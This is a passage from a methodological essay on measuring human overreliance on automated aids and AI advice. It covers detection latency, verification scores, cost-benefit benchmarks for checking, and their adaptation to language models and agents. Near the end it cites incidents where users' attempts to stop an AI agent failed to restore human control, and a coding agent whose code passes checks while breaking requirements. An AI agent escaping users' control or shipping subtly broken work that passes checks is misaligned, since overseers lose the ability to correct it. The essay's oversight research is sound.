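The published values are 58 per cent and 14.8 seconds. On this reading, pilots with the miss-prone aid caught almost no silent failures when they were busy, while pilots with no aid caught 92 per cent of failures. That would be strong evidence that the pilots with the miss-prone aid relied on it when busy, even though they watched the gauges most closely of any group when less busy. Other combinations could produce the same averages, so checking this reading would require the data on individual failures.

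A new study could avoid the problem by recording the times of the first look and the response for every failure, then subtracting the first from the second before averaging. It should also report announced and silent failures separately. Even with these changes, this experiment would have been too small. The miss-prone group had about eight pilots with three silent failures each, so it provided at most 24 latencies that could measure reliance, spread over two levels of workload.

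### Looking without noticing

Gaze data show whether a user looked at the evidence, but not whether the user took it in. Ben can glance at his gauge while thinking about the next sentence of his report and not register the pressure. Mumaw and Billman warn that a person may also be attending to something they hear, such as a radio message, while their eyes rest on a display.

People can look at displays about equally and still detect different kinds of error at very different rates. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were right 70, 85 or 95 per cent of the time. They divided their gaze fairly evenly among the displays, but failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Some difference is expected, because false alarms draw attention. The pilots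 with the perfect drone aid looked less at more reliable automation, but the even gaze in this study suggests that people don't always do so.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) shows more directly that people can consult the evidence and still accept a wrong answer. In its first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid gave 42 of them a diagnosis, while the other 14 had to find the cause themselves. All the students could click on a system reading to see it for ten seconds. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

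Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. A cross-checking measure based on click logs would have counted all 11 as careful.

The time they spent looking at each reading was more revealing. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis looked at each reading for longer than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted it looked for about as long as usual. The students who rejected it may have looked longer because they had already noticed that something didn't fit, so this doesn't show that looking longer leads people to notice errors.

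In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked the student what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. Of the 77 who rejected it, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

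Manzey and colleagues conclude that some people look at contradictory information without processing it attentively. The evidence is good but not conclusive. Four people are very few, and a student who has just accepted a diagnosis may remember the readings as fitting it. The researchers also recorded clicks instead of eye movements, so some students may have opened a reading and barely looked at it. An eye tracker could show whether they looked at the number, but not whether they understood it.

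People sometimes see the evidence without grasping what it means. Mumaw and Billman describe a study by Sarter and colleagues in which 20 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers put the autopilot into a mode that would stop the aircraft from beginning its planned descent. Sixteen pilots didn't correct the mode, although nine of them had looked directly at it on the display. Those nine may not have registered the mode or may not have known what it would do. Sarter and colleagues therefore also asked the pilots how each mode worked.

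Researchers can combine gaze data with responses to classify missed failures by what went wrong. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, did this with 26 postgraduate students who monitored simulated air traffic and had to report any warning they noticed. They distinguished between people who never looked at a warning, those who looked but did not report it, and those who reported it but misjudged what it meant. Gaze patterns differed markedly among the three kinds of failure.

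In a study of reliance, never looking is the clearest sign that a user wasn't checking. Looking without responding is ambiguous, because the user may have missed the problem or, like some drivers, waited for the aid to act. Manzey and colleagues stopped the task after the last failure and asked users what they had seen, which can help separate these cases.

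## Judging whether the reliance is too high

Slow responses, many finished reports and few glances at the gauge can show that Ben relies on his alarm, but not that he is wrong to do so. If the alarm fails once in ten years and the reports are urgent, leaving the gauge alone may be the best use of his time. Overreliance means relying on an aid more than is justified, given how reliable it is, how much effort checking takes and how much harm an error would do. Researchers who claim to have found overreliance therefore have to state how much checking would have been right.

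### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

Merritt and colleagues equate complacency with sub-optimal monitoring, which implies that an optimum exists. *Attention and complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) centres on this point, and *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) summarises the argument. Even an optimal monitor misses some signals, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. A researcher has to show that the user looked less often than an optimal monitor would have.

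Suppose a pressure drop stays visible for 10 seconds and Ben, given his other duties, divides his time best by looking every 20 seconds. Under the regular-look model, he sees a drop only if it begins in the 10 seconds before his next look, so he misses half of them even though he is looking as often as he should. A colleague who looks every 40 seconds misses three quarters. A single miss hardly distinguishes the two. Even four misses in a row would happen to Ben 6 per cent of the time and to his colleague 32 per cent of the time.

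A perfect detection score doesn't prove good monitoring either. Someone who looks every 5 seconds catches every drop but looks four times as often as is optimal, which leaves less time for the reports. Moray called such a monitor "sceptical" and one who looks at the optimal rate "eutactic".

Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacent". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance on the term's use in accident investigations, quotes their view that poor system design may be at fault instead. For example, a supervisor who gives Ben 20 reports an hour limits how often he can look at the gauge.

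### Calculating an optimum for the flight simulation

Bagheri and Jamieson worked out an optimum for the three tasks in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues: tracking, fuel management and watching the gauges behind the automated routine. They assumed that each look takes one second and that people can look at only one task at a time. They scored each task from 0 for perfect performance to 1 for complete failure. The score for the gauges was the share of the routine's failures that the person missed. The scores for the other two tasks were the share of time that the target or the fuel level spent outside its limits.

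To learn how each cost depended on looking, the researchers had people look at one task at fixed intervals, in time with a metronome. They then searched for the combination of looking rates x, y and z, in looks per second, with the lowest total:

total cost = gauge cost(x) + tracking cost(y) + fuel cost(z), where x + y + z is at most 1

The best solution was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the target every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. Someone who did this would look at the gauges at least twice during each ten-second malfunction. A missed malfunction is therefore fairly good evidence that the person looked too rarely or looked without noticing. Moray and Inagaki's objection is right in principle, but it is weaker against this simulation than the 20-second example suggests.

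The optimum was almost the same whether the routine caught 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of malfunctions. Bagheri and Jamieson present this as a finding, but it follows largely from how they scored misses. Missing every failure in a ten-minute block carried a penalty of 1, whether the block contained two failures or seven. If each missed failure carried a fixed penalty instead, a look would be worth less with the more reliable routine, and the optimum would involve fewer looks. The researchers' scoring is defensible because they had told participants that the three tasks were equally important. But at a waterworks, where each missed failure could burn out a pump, the number of misses would matter.

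Bagheri and Jamieson compared this optimum with eye movements they had recorded from 24 people in a repeat of the original experiment. People whose aid stayed at the higher reliability looked at the gauges less often than the other groups, and their monitoring was significantly worse than the optimum. Their monitoring became more efficient after the third of 12 blocks, and by the eighth it was much like everyone else's. The researchers take this as evidence against complacency, because complacency should grow the longer people use a reliable aid.

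That conclusion is only partly convincing. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, looking too rarely in the early blocks was complacent even if it didn't last. The group also kept detecting fewer failures than the others after it began looking more often, which could mean that people were looking without noticing the failures. With about six people in the group and two failures per block, there is too little data to settle either point.

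People may also fall short of an optimum for reasons that have little to do with the aid. In all the groups, people tended to look at the fuel more often than the model's optimum and at the target less often. Bagheri and Jamieson also assumed that people make their checks at regular intervals and never look away from the screen, so they treat the optimum as a reference point rather than a goal.

### What a check is worth

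A simpler standard suits advice that comes case by case. A check is worth making if:

probability of error × chance that checking finds it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose it takes Anna one minute to read a maintenance report for herself, and that reading it reveals 90 per cent of the program's wrong recommendations. Following a wrong recommendation wastes 100 minutes of repair work. If the program is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 100 = 1.8 minutes on average, so it is worth the minute it takes. If the program is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, a check saves only 0.45 minutes, and Anna should accept the recommendation unread. The break-even error rate is:

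cost of checking ÷ (chance that checking finds the error × loss avoided) = 1 ÷ (0.9 × 100) = 1.1 per cent

By this standard, whether a behaviour is sensible depends on the program's error rate. Accepting every recommendation unread is overreliance at an error rate of 2 per cent, while reading every report wastes time at 0.5 per cent.

The chance that a check finds an error matters as much as the error rate. If the reports are so vague that reading them reveals only 40 per cent of errors, a check at the 2 per cent error rate saves 0.8 minutes and is no longer worthwhile. Researchers can estimate this chance from the unaided baseline.

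The simple formula leaves out the harm that checking can do. If reading the report leads Anna to overrule 1 per cent of correct recommendations, and each mistake also wastes 100 minutes, she loses an average of 0.98 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.98 minutes per check. This reduces the net saving from 1.8 to 0.82 minutes, which is less time than the check takes.

An average error rate can hide large differences in risk between cases. Suppose a fifth of the reports are about old pumps, and the program is wrong on 8 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the others. The overall rate is still 2 per cent. The table compares three ways to handle 100 reports, using the original costs and leaving out harm from checking.

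| What Anna reads | Time spent | Time saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report | 100 min | 180 min | 80 min |
| Only reports on old pumps | 20 min | 144 min | 124 min |
| Every fifth report, whatever the pump | 20 min | 36 min | 16 min |

Someone who reads only the reports on old pumps checks a fifth of the cases and does better than someone who checks them all. Someone who reads every fifth report checks just as many cases but gains very little, so a study that reported only the number of cases checked would give both people the same score.

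### What users believe and what they stand to lose

The formula needs an error rate, but users act on the rate they believe is true. If Ben thinks his alarm misses one failure in 200 when it actually misses one in 50, he may be right not to check, given what he believes. His estimate is wrong, and showing him the alarm's record might correct it. If he knows the true rate and still doesn't check, he may care less about the pump than his employer does, and showing him the record won't change that.

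Gemma Innes-Jones proposed a similar division in a 2012 conference paper that an Aerossurance article describes. She would replace the label "complacency" with two questions, whether people perceived the risk and whether they were willing to tolerate it. One of the article's examples is a team of railway workers who were nearly hit by a train near Doncaster in 2015. They had walked along the line earlier that day with trains running, and because nothing had happened, they assumed they could do it again after lunch.

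A short run of correct recommendations is very little evidence that an aid is reliable. If Anna begins by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, and then sees n correct recommendations in a row, her best estimate of the error rate is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 20 correct recommendations, the estimate is still 4.5 per cent. It takes 88 to bring it down to the break-even rate of 1.1 per cent. If she stops checking before then, she stops learning how often the program is wrong, unless its errors come to light in some other way.

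Researchers can ask participants to estimate the aid's error rate after each block. The question may make people suspicious, so it is safer to ask some of them only at the end.

The loss is even harder to establish, because many experiments never set one. Manzey and colleagues paid the students who supervised their simulated space capsule €70 for completing the study. In the first of their two experiments, the aid made one wrong diagnosis in 19, and 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed that fault correctly. A useless repair took 60 seconds. If finding the real fault took another minute, accepting the wrong diagnosis would cost two minutes, and checking a diagnosis would save on average:

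1/19 × 13/14 × 120 = 5.9 seconds

A student who spent more than six seconds on each check would therefore lose time overall. In a real capsule, though, a missed error could endanger the crew's oxygen supply, and that far larger loss would make checking clearly worthwhile. Students who skipped a check may have been treating the task as a game, or may have misjudged the aid. The researchers had warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, so skipping a check went against instructions, whether or not checking was worth the time.

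Experimenters could make the costs of errors and time explicit by paying a bonus that falls by a known amount for each error a participant accepts, and by a smaller amount for time spent. But this would make the experiment less like work where nobody says how much a mistake costs.

### Counting the information that users inspect

Bahner, Hueper and Manzey answered Moray and Inagaki's demand for a benchmark in 2008 by specifying what a user has to inspect. The researchers analyse each fault in advance and list the readings that someone needs in order to confirm or reject the aid's diagnosis. They then calculate:

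verification score = necessary readings inspected ÷ necessary readings

In the space-capsule simulation, the simplest faults required two readings and those of medium difficulty required three or four. For the hardest, the user also had to make two adjustments to the system and see what happened. Readings counted only if the user opened them between the alarm and the first repair order. Manzey and colleagues kept a separate score for relevant readings, which also included those that were useful but not required.

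Unlike detection latency, the score provides data on every diagnosis the aid makes, including the correct ones. It also avoids the circularity of calling someone complacent only after an error.

The score is an incomplete standard for overreliance. The list shows what a full check includes, but not whether one is worth making. By the cost-benefit standard, someone using a very reliable aid could be right to inspect nothing. The score works best where rules or instructions already require a full check, as they did here.

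Earlier studies suggested that the score predicts errors quite well. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one 2008 study and 75 per cent in another. Most of them tended not to verify the aid's diagnoses properly, and only a minority had checked everything they needed to.

The first of the 2012 experiments tested whether checking depends on how much the aid does. One aid gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third also carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. A fourth group had no aid. There were five 40-minute blocks with six faults each, and everyone worked without an aid in the first and last. In the middle three blocks, the aids diagnosed all six faults correctly. The wrong diagnosis was for a seventh fault, added to the fourth block.

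Students did two secondary tasks throughout. They had to record the carbon dioxide level within five seconds of each full minute, and click on a "communication link" icon that appeared at random about twice a minute. The researchers scored both tasks only while a fault was present. That suits an aid of this kind, because students had to check its advice while doing the other tasks.

With the most automated aid, carbon dioxide records improved as soon as the aid became available. They improved more slowly with the other two aids and hardly changed without an aid. Times to click on the icon did not differ significantly. The immediate gain is weak evidence of reduced checking, because the most automated aid also took over the repair work.

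Fault-finding times are more suggestive. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but students with the most automated one ordered a repair after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with 28.3 and 28.5 seconds for the other two groups. Some of that difference arose because students with the most automated aid checked the hardest faults less thoroughly. Most of them opened the necessary readings but tended to leave out the adjustments.

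Across all the aids, the verification score averaged 97.6 per cent for the simplest faults, 93.1 per cent for medium ones and 91.1 per cent for the hardest. People therefore checked less when checking took more effort, as the cost-benefit formula predicts. Whether they cut back too far depends on the loss from a wrong repair, which nobody had specified.

Yet the students with the most automated aid were not more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Five of the 14 did, compared with six and seven in the other groups, and the differences were not significant. Many of the students who accepted it had inspected everything on the list, so a high verification score does not rule out overreliance.

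### How checking changed with experience

In the first experiment, students inspected fewer relevant readings from block to block, but the share of necessary readings they inspected stayed at about 93.5 per cent. They had learned which information they could do without, which Manzey and colleagues describe as an optimisation. The researchers could see this because they listed the necessary readings separately from the relevant ones. A simple count of clicks would have shown only a decline in checking, which could be mistaken for growing complacency.

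The second experiment used only the most automated aid and divided 88 students into four equal groups. Two groups received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and two did not. Within each pair, one group then saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and the other saw 20. The researchers told everyone to expect five blocks, so that nobody could anticipate the end.

| | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones |
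|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An early failure reduced acceptance of the wrong diagnosis from 9 of 44 students to 2 of 44. The difference is statistically significant, though an exact test on these counts gives a p-value only just below 0.05. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not significantly increase acceptance, and among students with no earlier failure, those who saw the longer run accepted the wrong diagnosis less often. Twenty correct diagnoses over two hours may be too few to show how habits form over months.

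In the two longer sessions, students who had experienced an early failure of the aid inspected 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, and the others inspected 92.0 per cent. Neither group's score changed reliably over the four blocks. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but checking stayed almost complete. A trust questionnaire late in the session would therefore have suggested that the failure's effect was fading, even though its effect on checking persisted.

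This comparison comes closer than most to showing overreliance. Students who had met a failure checked more and accepted fewer wrong diagnoses, but did not take significantly longer to verify each one. If the extra checking took almost no extra time, it would have been worthwhile for the other students even if accepting a wrong diagnosis did very little harm. However, each of the longer groups had only 22 students, which could have been too few to detect a difference of a few seconds.

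*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The 2012 result suggests that experiencing a failure can reduce the bias, although two students accepted a wrong diagnosis even after seeing the aid fail.

### Aids that are right less than 70 per cent of the time

An aid can be so unreliable that people do worse with it than without it. Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments on diagnostic aids in a 2007 review and estimated that this happens below about 70 per cent reliability. Researchers often use the figure as a rule of thumb for how reliable an aid has to be.

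If people could use an aid perfectly, there would be no such threshold, because they could always ignore a bad aid. Suppose a user is checking scans for a fault, faults are present half the time, and the user alone is right on 84 per cent of scans. Signal detection theory gives the best score the user could achieve with a yes-or-no aid whose errors are independent of their own. An ideal user leans towards the answer given by the aid by an amount that matches the aid's reliability.

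| Aid is right | User ignores it | User always follows it | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 60% | 85% |
| 85% | 84% | 85% | 91% |
| 96% | 84% | 96% | 97% |

A person who ignores the weakest aid does almost as well as possible, while one who follows it blindly does very badly. Following the best aid blindly loses only one percentage point, which the time saved might easily justify. Skill in combining the aid's advice with one's own judgment matters most when the aid's quality is between these extremes.

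*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, compared people with an optimal benchmark at these three levels of reliability. It found that aids that were right 85 or 96 per cent of the time improved people's ability to discriminate more than an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time did. But people came closer to the optimum with less reliable aids. The table suggests this is because a user who mostly ignores a poor aid is already close to ideal, so coming close to the optimum is not necessarily a sign of skilful use.

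People who perform worse with an aid may be overrelying on it, meaning they give its advice too much weight. They may also be losing time and attention to its alarms, but that isn't overreliance. Lost attention may explain why users of either imperfect aid in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues tracked worse than people with no aid.

The 70 per cent figure also depends on what researchers count. The drone aids that Wickens and colleagues called 60 per cent reliable would have been 96 per cent reliable if the researchers had counted their four errors over 100 short intervals, most of them uneventful. The threshold should also depend on how well people do without the aid and on which errors are serious. An aid that is right 65 per cent of the time could help someone choose among nine possible faults, but would be little use to an expert choosing between two. In the later flight simulation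 by Onnasch and colleagues, an alarm that signalled only 69 per cent of critical events still improved monitoring. The estimate is a reasonable warning about weak aids, but researchers can't use it to judge whether the users of a particular aid rely on it too much.

### What to report before calling it overreliance

A study can support a claim about reliance by showing that latency, secondary-task performance or checking differs from the unaided baseline. To support a claim of overreliance, it also needs a benchmark for appropriate reliance, and readers can judge that benchmark only if the study reports what went into it.

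| What to report | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| How often the aid was wrong, and on which cases | The script or the aid's record, with misses and false alarms separate |
| What users knew and believed about its reliability | The instructions, the errors they had met and their own estimates |
| How often checking finds an error | People who do the same cases without the aid |
| What a check costs | Time per check and any loss on the secondary task |
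| What an undetected error costs | Bonuses and penalties, or the consequences in the real job |
| How much checking would have been best | A calculation from the figures above |
| How much users actually checked | Glances, clicks or latencies, with a confidence interval |

The study should then show that users checked less than the benchmark, by more than chance would explain. It should also use the benchmark to look for users who checked too much. If users' beliefs about the aid's error rate were wrong, a second calculation based on those beliefs can show whether users only misjudged the error rate or also checked the wrong amount given what they believed.

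When the loss from an undetected error is unknown, as it often will be, researchers can report how large it would have to be for checking to be worthwhile. If a check took ten seconds in the first space-capsule experiment, the break-even loss would be 10 ÷ (1/19 × 13/14), or about three and a half minutes. Readers can call an unchecked diagnosis overreliance only if they think the loss from a wrong repair is greater than that. Without a break-even figure, it is more accurate to report wrong-advice acceptance, which was 18 of 42 students in that experiment, and not call it "overreliance".

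## Adapting the measures to language models and AI agents

A pump alarm is either right or wrong at any moment. A language model, which generates text or code in reply to a request, might give Anna a 300-word assessment of a pump that contains one unmarked false sentence. She needs more than a minute to read the text, and the mistake may do no harm until the pump fails a month later. An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions towards a goal, may act on its own mistake before anyone reads about it. Researchers can still measure detection latency and secondary-task performance with these aids, but they have to redefine when an error begins and reconsider what a slow response means.

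### When an error in text begins

Suppose Anna reads four words a second and corrects any error five seconds after reaching it. If we time her from the moment the text appears, she takes 15 seconds to correct an error at word 40 and 75 seconds to correct one at word 280, although she was equally watchful both times. Timing her from the moment she reaches the error gives a latency of 5 seconds in both cases.

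An eye tracker can record fairly well when a person reads the error. Without one, researchers can show the text one paragraph at a time and log when each paragraph opens, though this may make people read parts they would have skipped. Programmers jump around in code, so researchers can start timing when the faulty line first appears on the screen, which may be some time before the programmer reads it.

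The clock should start when the reader could first recognise the error, which may be after the error appears. If the second paragraph gives the pump's age as 12 years and the fifth gives it as 20, the clock should start at the fifth paragraph. If only the maintenance log shows that the age is wrong, the clock should start at the claim, provided that Anna could open the log.

An omission has no position in the text, so the clock can start when the reader finishes the passage where the missing information belonged. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. This is a good reason to analyse omissions separately, although it doesn't show that people find them equally hard.

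An agent's error, the first visible sign of it and its consequences can occur at different times. Suppose Ben asks an agent to order a new seal. The agent misreads the part number at 10:00, the wrong number appears in an activity log at 10:02, and the agent sends the order at 10:05. A week later, the seal arrives and doesn't fit. Ben could not have caught the error before 10:02, so his response time should be measured from then, and he had three minutes to prevent the order. If he finds out only when the seal arrives, recording a missed error and a late discovery is more useful than recording a response time of one week.

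An agent may also repeat its mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes errors that an agent retains and reuses, and single errors that influence several later events. If the wrong part number also ends up in the stock list, Ben has another chance to notice it. Researchers should keep the original starting time and note which trace he noticed. They can also count latency in steps. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

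*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents and found 60 in which users had evidence of a problem but too little time to prevent its immediate consequence. In another 42, users recognised the problem, but their attempt to stop the agent or hand over the work did not restore human control. Neither group of incidents is evidence of reliance, so researchers should measure response time up to the user's first attempt to intervene and record separately when the agent stopped.

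### Planting and logging the errors

The surest way to match correct and wrong outputs is to prepare two versions of each text that differ only in the error. Half the users see assessment 12 with the right pressure and assessment 13 with a wrong one, and the other half see the reverse. Lu and colleagues used different texts but chose film reviews of 280 to 300 words, which keeps reading time similar but does not guarantee equal difficulty. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on financial briefs, suggests errors that hardly change a text's length, such as transposed digits or a figure from an earlier period or another company.

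People who write the assessment without the model never see its false sentence, so they cannot serve as the baseline for response times. A better comparison group receives the same text and only looks for errors. If those readers correct the false sentence 6 seconds after reaching it and ordinary users take 20 seconds, closer attention could remove 14 seconds of the users' delay.

Here is how the log might look for one error and four users. A check means opening the maintenance log.

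| Seconds after the text appears | Anna | Ben | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the error | 40 | Never | 42 | 38 |
| First check | 44 | Never | 47 | Never |
| First correction | 58 | Never | Never | Never |
| Submits the assessment | 95 | 15 | 100 | 76 |

Only Anna has a complete latency, 18 seconds. Clara checked but missed the error, and David read past it. Ben submitted the text before he reached the false sentence, so a study that analysed only participants who reached it would exclude its most reliant user. Studies therefore need to report latencies alongside the share of all planted errors that went uncorrected, which is three in four here.

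Submission also complicates survival analysis, since people tend to submit a text because they have noticed nothing wrong. Clara and David should therefore count as never having corrected the error, like drivers who crash without braking, and not as lost to observation.

The log should include unnecessary corrections too, since someone who disputes everything will catch every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's judgements of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often after correct outputs (17 per cent) as after planted errors (21 per cent), so a log of revisions alone would have shown little response to the errors. But an expert whose own rating was already right had no reason to change it, so researchers need to decide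 in advance what counts as a correction in their task.

### Decision time

Decision time is the time from when the advice appears to the user's final answer. It is easy to collect because every case has one, whether or not the advice is wrong. Detection latency exists only when there is an error and the user responds to it. A user who is slow to respond to a silent alarm failure has probably not been checking, whereas a user who takes a long time over a written recommendation may be checking it carefully.

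People read at different speeds, so it is more useful to compare each person's response times on wrong advice with their own times on correct advice. Suppose one user averages 42 seconds on wrong advice and 40 on correct advice, while another averages 65 and 41. These times suggest that the second user scrutinized the wrong advice more than the correct advice and the first did not, but interpreting either result requires knowing whether the user ultimately accepted the wrong advice.

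| Time on wrong advice | Time on correct advice | Decision on wrong advice | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 s | 40 s | Accepted | The user didn't check, or checked every case and missed the error |
| 42 s | 40 s | Rejected | The user knew the answer, or checked every case equally well |
| 65 s | 41 s | Accepted | The user had doubts but gave in, or found the case hard |
| 65 s | 41 s | Rejected | The user examined the advice and caught the error, or spent the time working out a replacement |

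Chance also affects the comparison. If a user's times vary with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and the session contains 5 wrong and 45 correct recommendations, the standard error of the difference is:

20 × √(1/5 + 1/45) = 9.4 seconds

The 95 per cent margin is about 18 seconds either way. A difference of 24 seconds is therefore probably real, but a difference of 2 seconds is consistent with either a good deal of extra scrutiny or none.

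Extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues gave 428 people an AI recommendation on each film review, and gave some of them another person's opinion as well. The second opinion lengthened decisions and reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but people also rejected more correct advice, and their accuracy did not change significantly. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) cites a clinical annotation study by Levy and colleagues in which people spent longer on cases with incorrect recommendations and were still less accurate on them. Those cases may have been harder, so the same case should appear with both correct and wrong advice.

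### Decisions against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues' experiments predate current AI agents and used simulated advice on logic puzzles, but they show what average decision times can hide. Participants applied a list of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some people saw its advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it.

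In an experiment with 316 people, half worked for 20 minutes with no timer. The other half saw the time left in the session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, but they could keep working after the countdown ended. The acceptance rates below include second-best recommendations, which earned half marks.

| | Time without timers | Poor advice accepted | Time with timers | Poor advice accepted |
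|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 76 s | 41% | 41 s | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 s | 36% | 55 s | 44% |
| No advice | 86 s | – | 44 s | – |

With the timers running, people who saw the advice first were only 3 seconds faster than people with no advice. Judged by decision time alone, they seem to have worked almost as hard, but they accepted 59 per cent of the poor recommendations. The published averages pool good and poor advice, so they can't show whether people slowed down when the AI was wrong.

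An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off between five-minute blocks. Once people had worked under time pressure, they stayed fast after the timers disappeared. A study of decision time should therefore use separate groups for the timed and untimed conditions.

Swaroop and colleagues also report that people who accepted more poor advice tended to answer faster. They give correlations of −0.04 and −0.02, which are far too small to produce the very low p-values printed beside them with about 138 people per analysis. These figures may be regression coefficients, which wouldn't show how strong the relationship was.

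### Choosing to use a model, doubting it and checking it

A person can also rely on a generative model by choosing to use it before seeing its output. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured this choice in 577 participants, who first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

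Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They did not differ significantly by whether the tool had failed on easy diagrams ($0.23) or hard ones ($0.25). If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, an attempt would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. From one error to five, bids fell by 6 cents while the value of an attempt fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill or disliked the risk, so the bids don't show that they relied on the tool too little when it was good.

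These bids are closer to the time a pilot leaves an autopilot engaged. They don't measure checking, since participants saw the results of their prompts only at the end. A user might bid a lot for a tool and still examine everything it produces.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews evidence on advisers, such as airline chatbots and medical assistants, that produce plausible but false information. It separates three things a study might measure: skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A person can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error.

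All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. None of the listed outcomes is a response time. Researchers have often inferred from a change in reliance that people became more skeptical or checked more. The log described above would let them track skepticism and checking separately. The time to the first check is evidence of doubt, the check itself is attempted verification, and a correction shows that the verification succeeded.

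The review also found that general warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. A general warning on the consent form may therefore do less to alert participants to a planted error than researchers fear. Warning them about the type of claim that contains the error would be riskier.

### Accuracy after the advice turns bad

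Liu's stress test measures how much of their performance people retain when AI advice becomes unreliable. Liu applied it to existing data from five studies with 1,074 people. In one, 244 people each made 24 judgements about art, five of them with misleading advice. Accuracy on those five fell from 0.512 before the advice to 0.340 after it. In a similar study of 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, accuracy fell from 0.510 to 0.439.

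People answered before and after the advice, so the fall in accuracy reflects the correct answers they gave up minus the mistakes they fixed. Accuracy fell less in the dermatology group, but the tasks also differed, so expertise may not be the reason. The analysis also contains no response times, so it doesn't show whether people who kept their correct answers examined the advice closely or ignored it.

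Data from a chess study come nearer to detection latency. For one group, the AI's suggestions were right 80 per cent of the time for 20 trials and 20 per cent of the time for the next ten. The share of good final moves was 0.696 in trials 11 to 20, 0.208 in trials 21 to 25 and 0.328 in trials 26 to 30. People's moves before they saw the advice showed no comparable drop. Liu summarises the result by dividing both later scores by the earlier one and averaging:

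(0.208 ÷ 0.696 + 0.328 ÷ 0.696) ÷ 2 = 0.385

People kept about 39 per cent of their earlier performance. Of the 48 people who did well enough at the start for an individual score to be meaningful, about four were back to 90 per cent of their starting performance in the last five trials.

People would score 0.208 by following every suggestion from an AI that is right 20 per cent of the time. But the starting score of 0.696 included the benefit of good advice, so even someone who noticed the change at once and ignored the AI from then on would have fallen to their own unaided level. The 0.385 therefore reflects both the loss of good advice and the harm from following bad advice. Comparing each person's moves before and after the advice in trials 21 to 30 would separate the two. The partial recovery suggests that some people adapted within ten trials, although averages over five trials can't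 show when each of them noticed.

Another dataset shows why difficulty has to be matched. When 258 people planned trips with misleading advice, final accuracy ranged from 0.209 to 0.721 across six versions of the task. Most of that difference was already present before people saw the advice, so it doesn't mainly reflect vulnerability to bad advice. Average accuracy fell only from 0.473 to 0.457.

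### Silent defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest among recent experiments to the classic test of a silent failure. Thirty-six people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. A passed check resembled the green "OK" light in the 1992 flight simulation, which stayed on while a malfunction went unreported.

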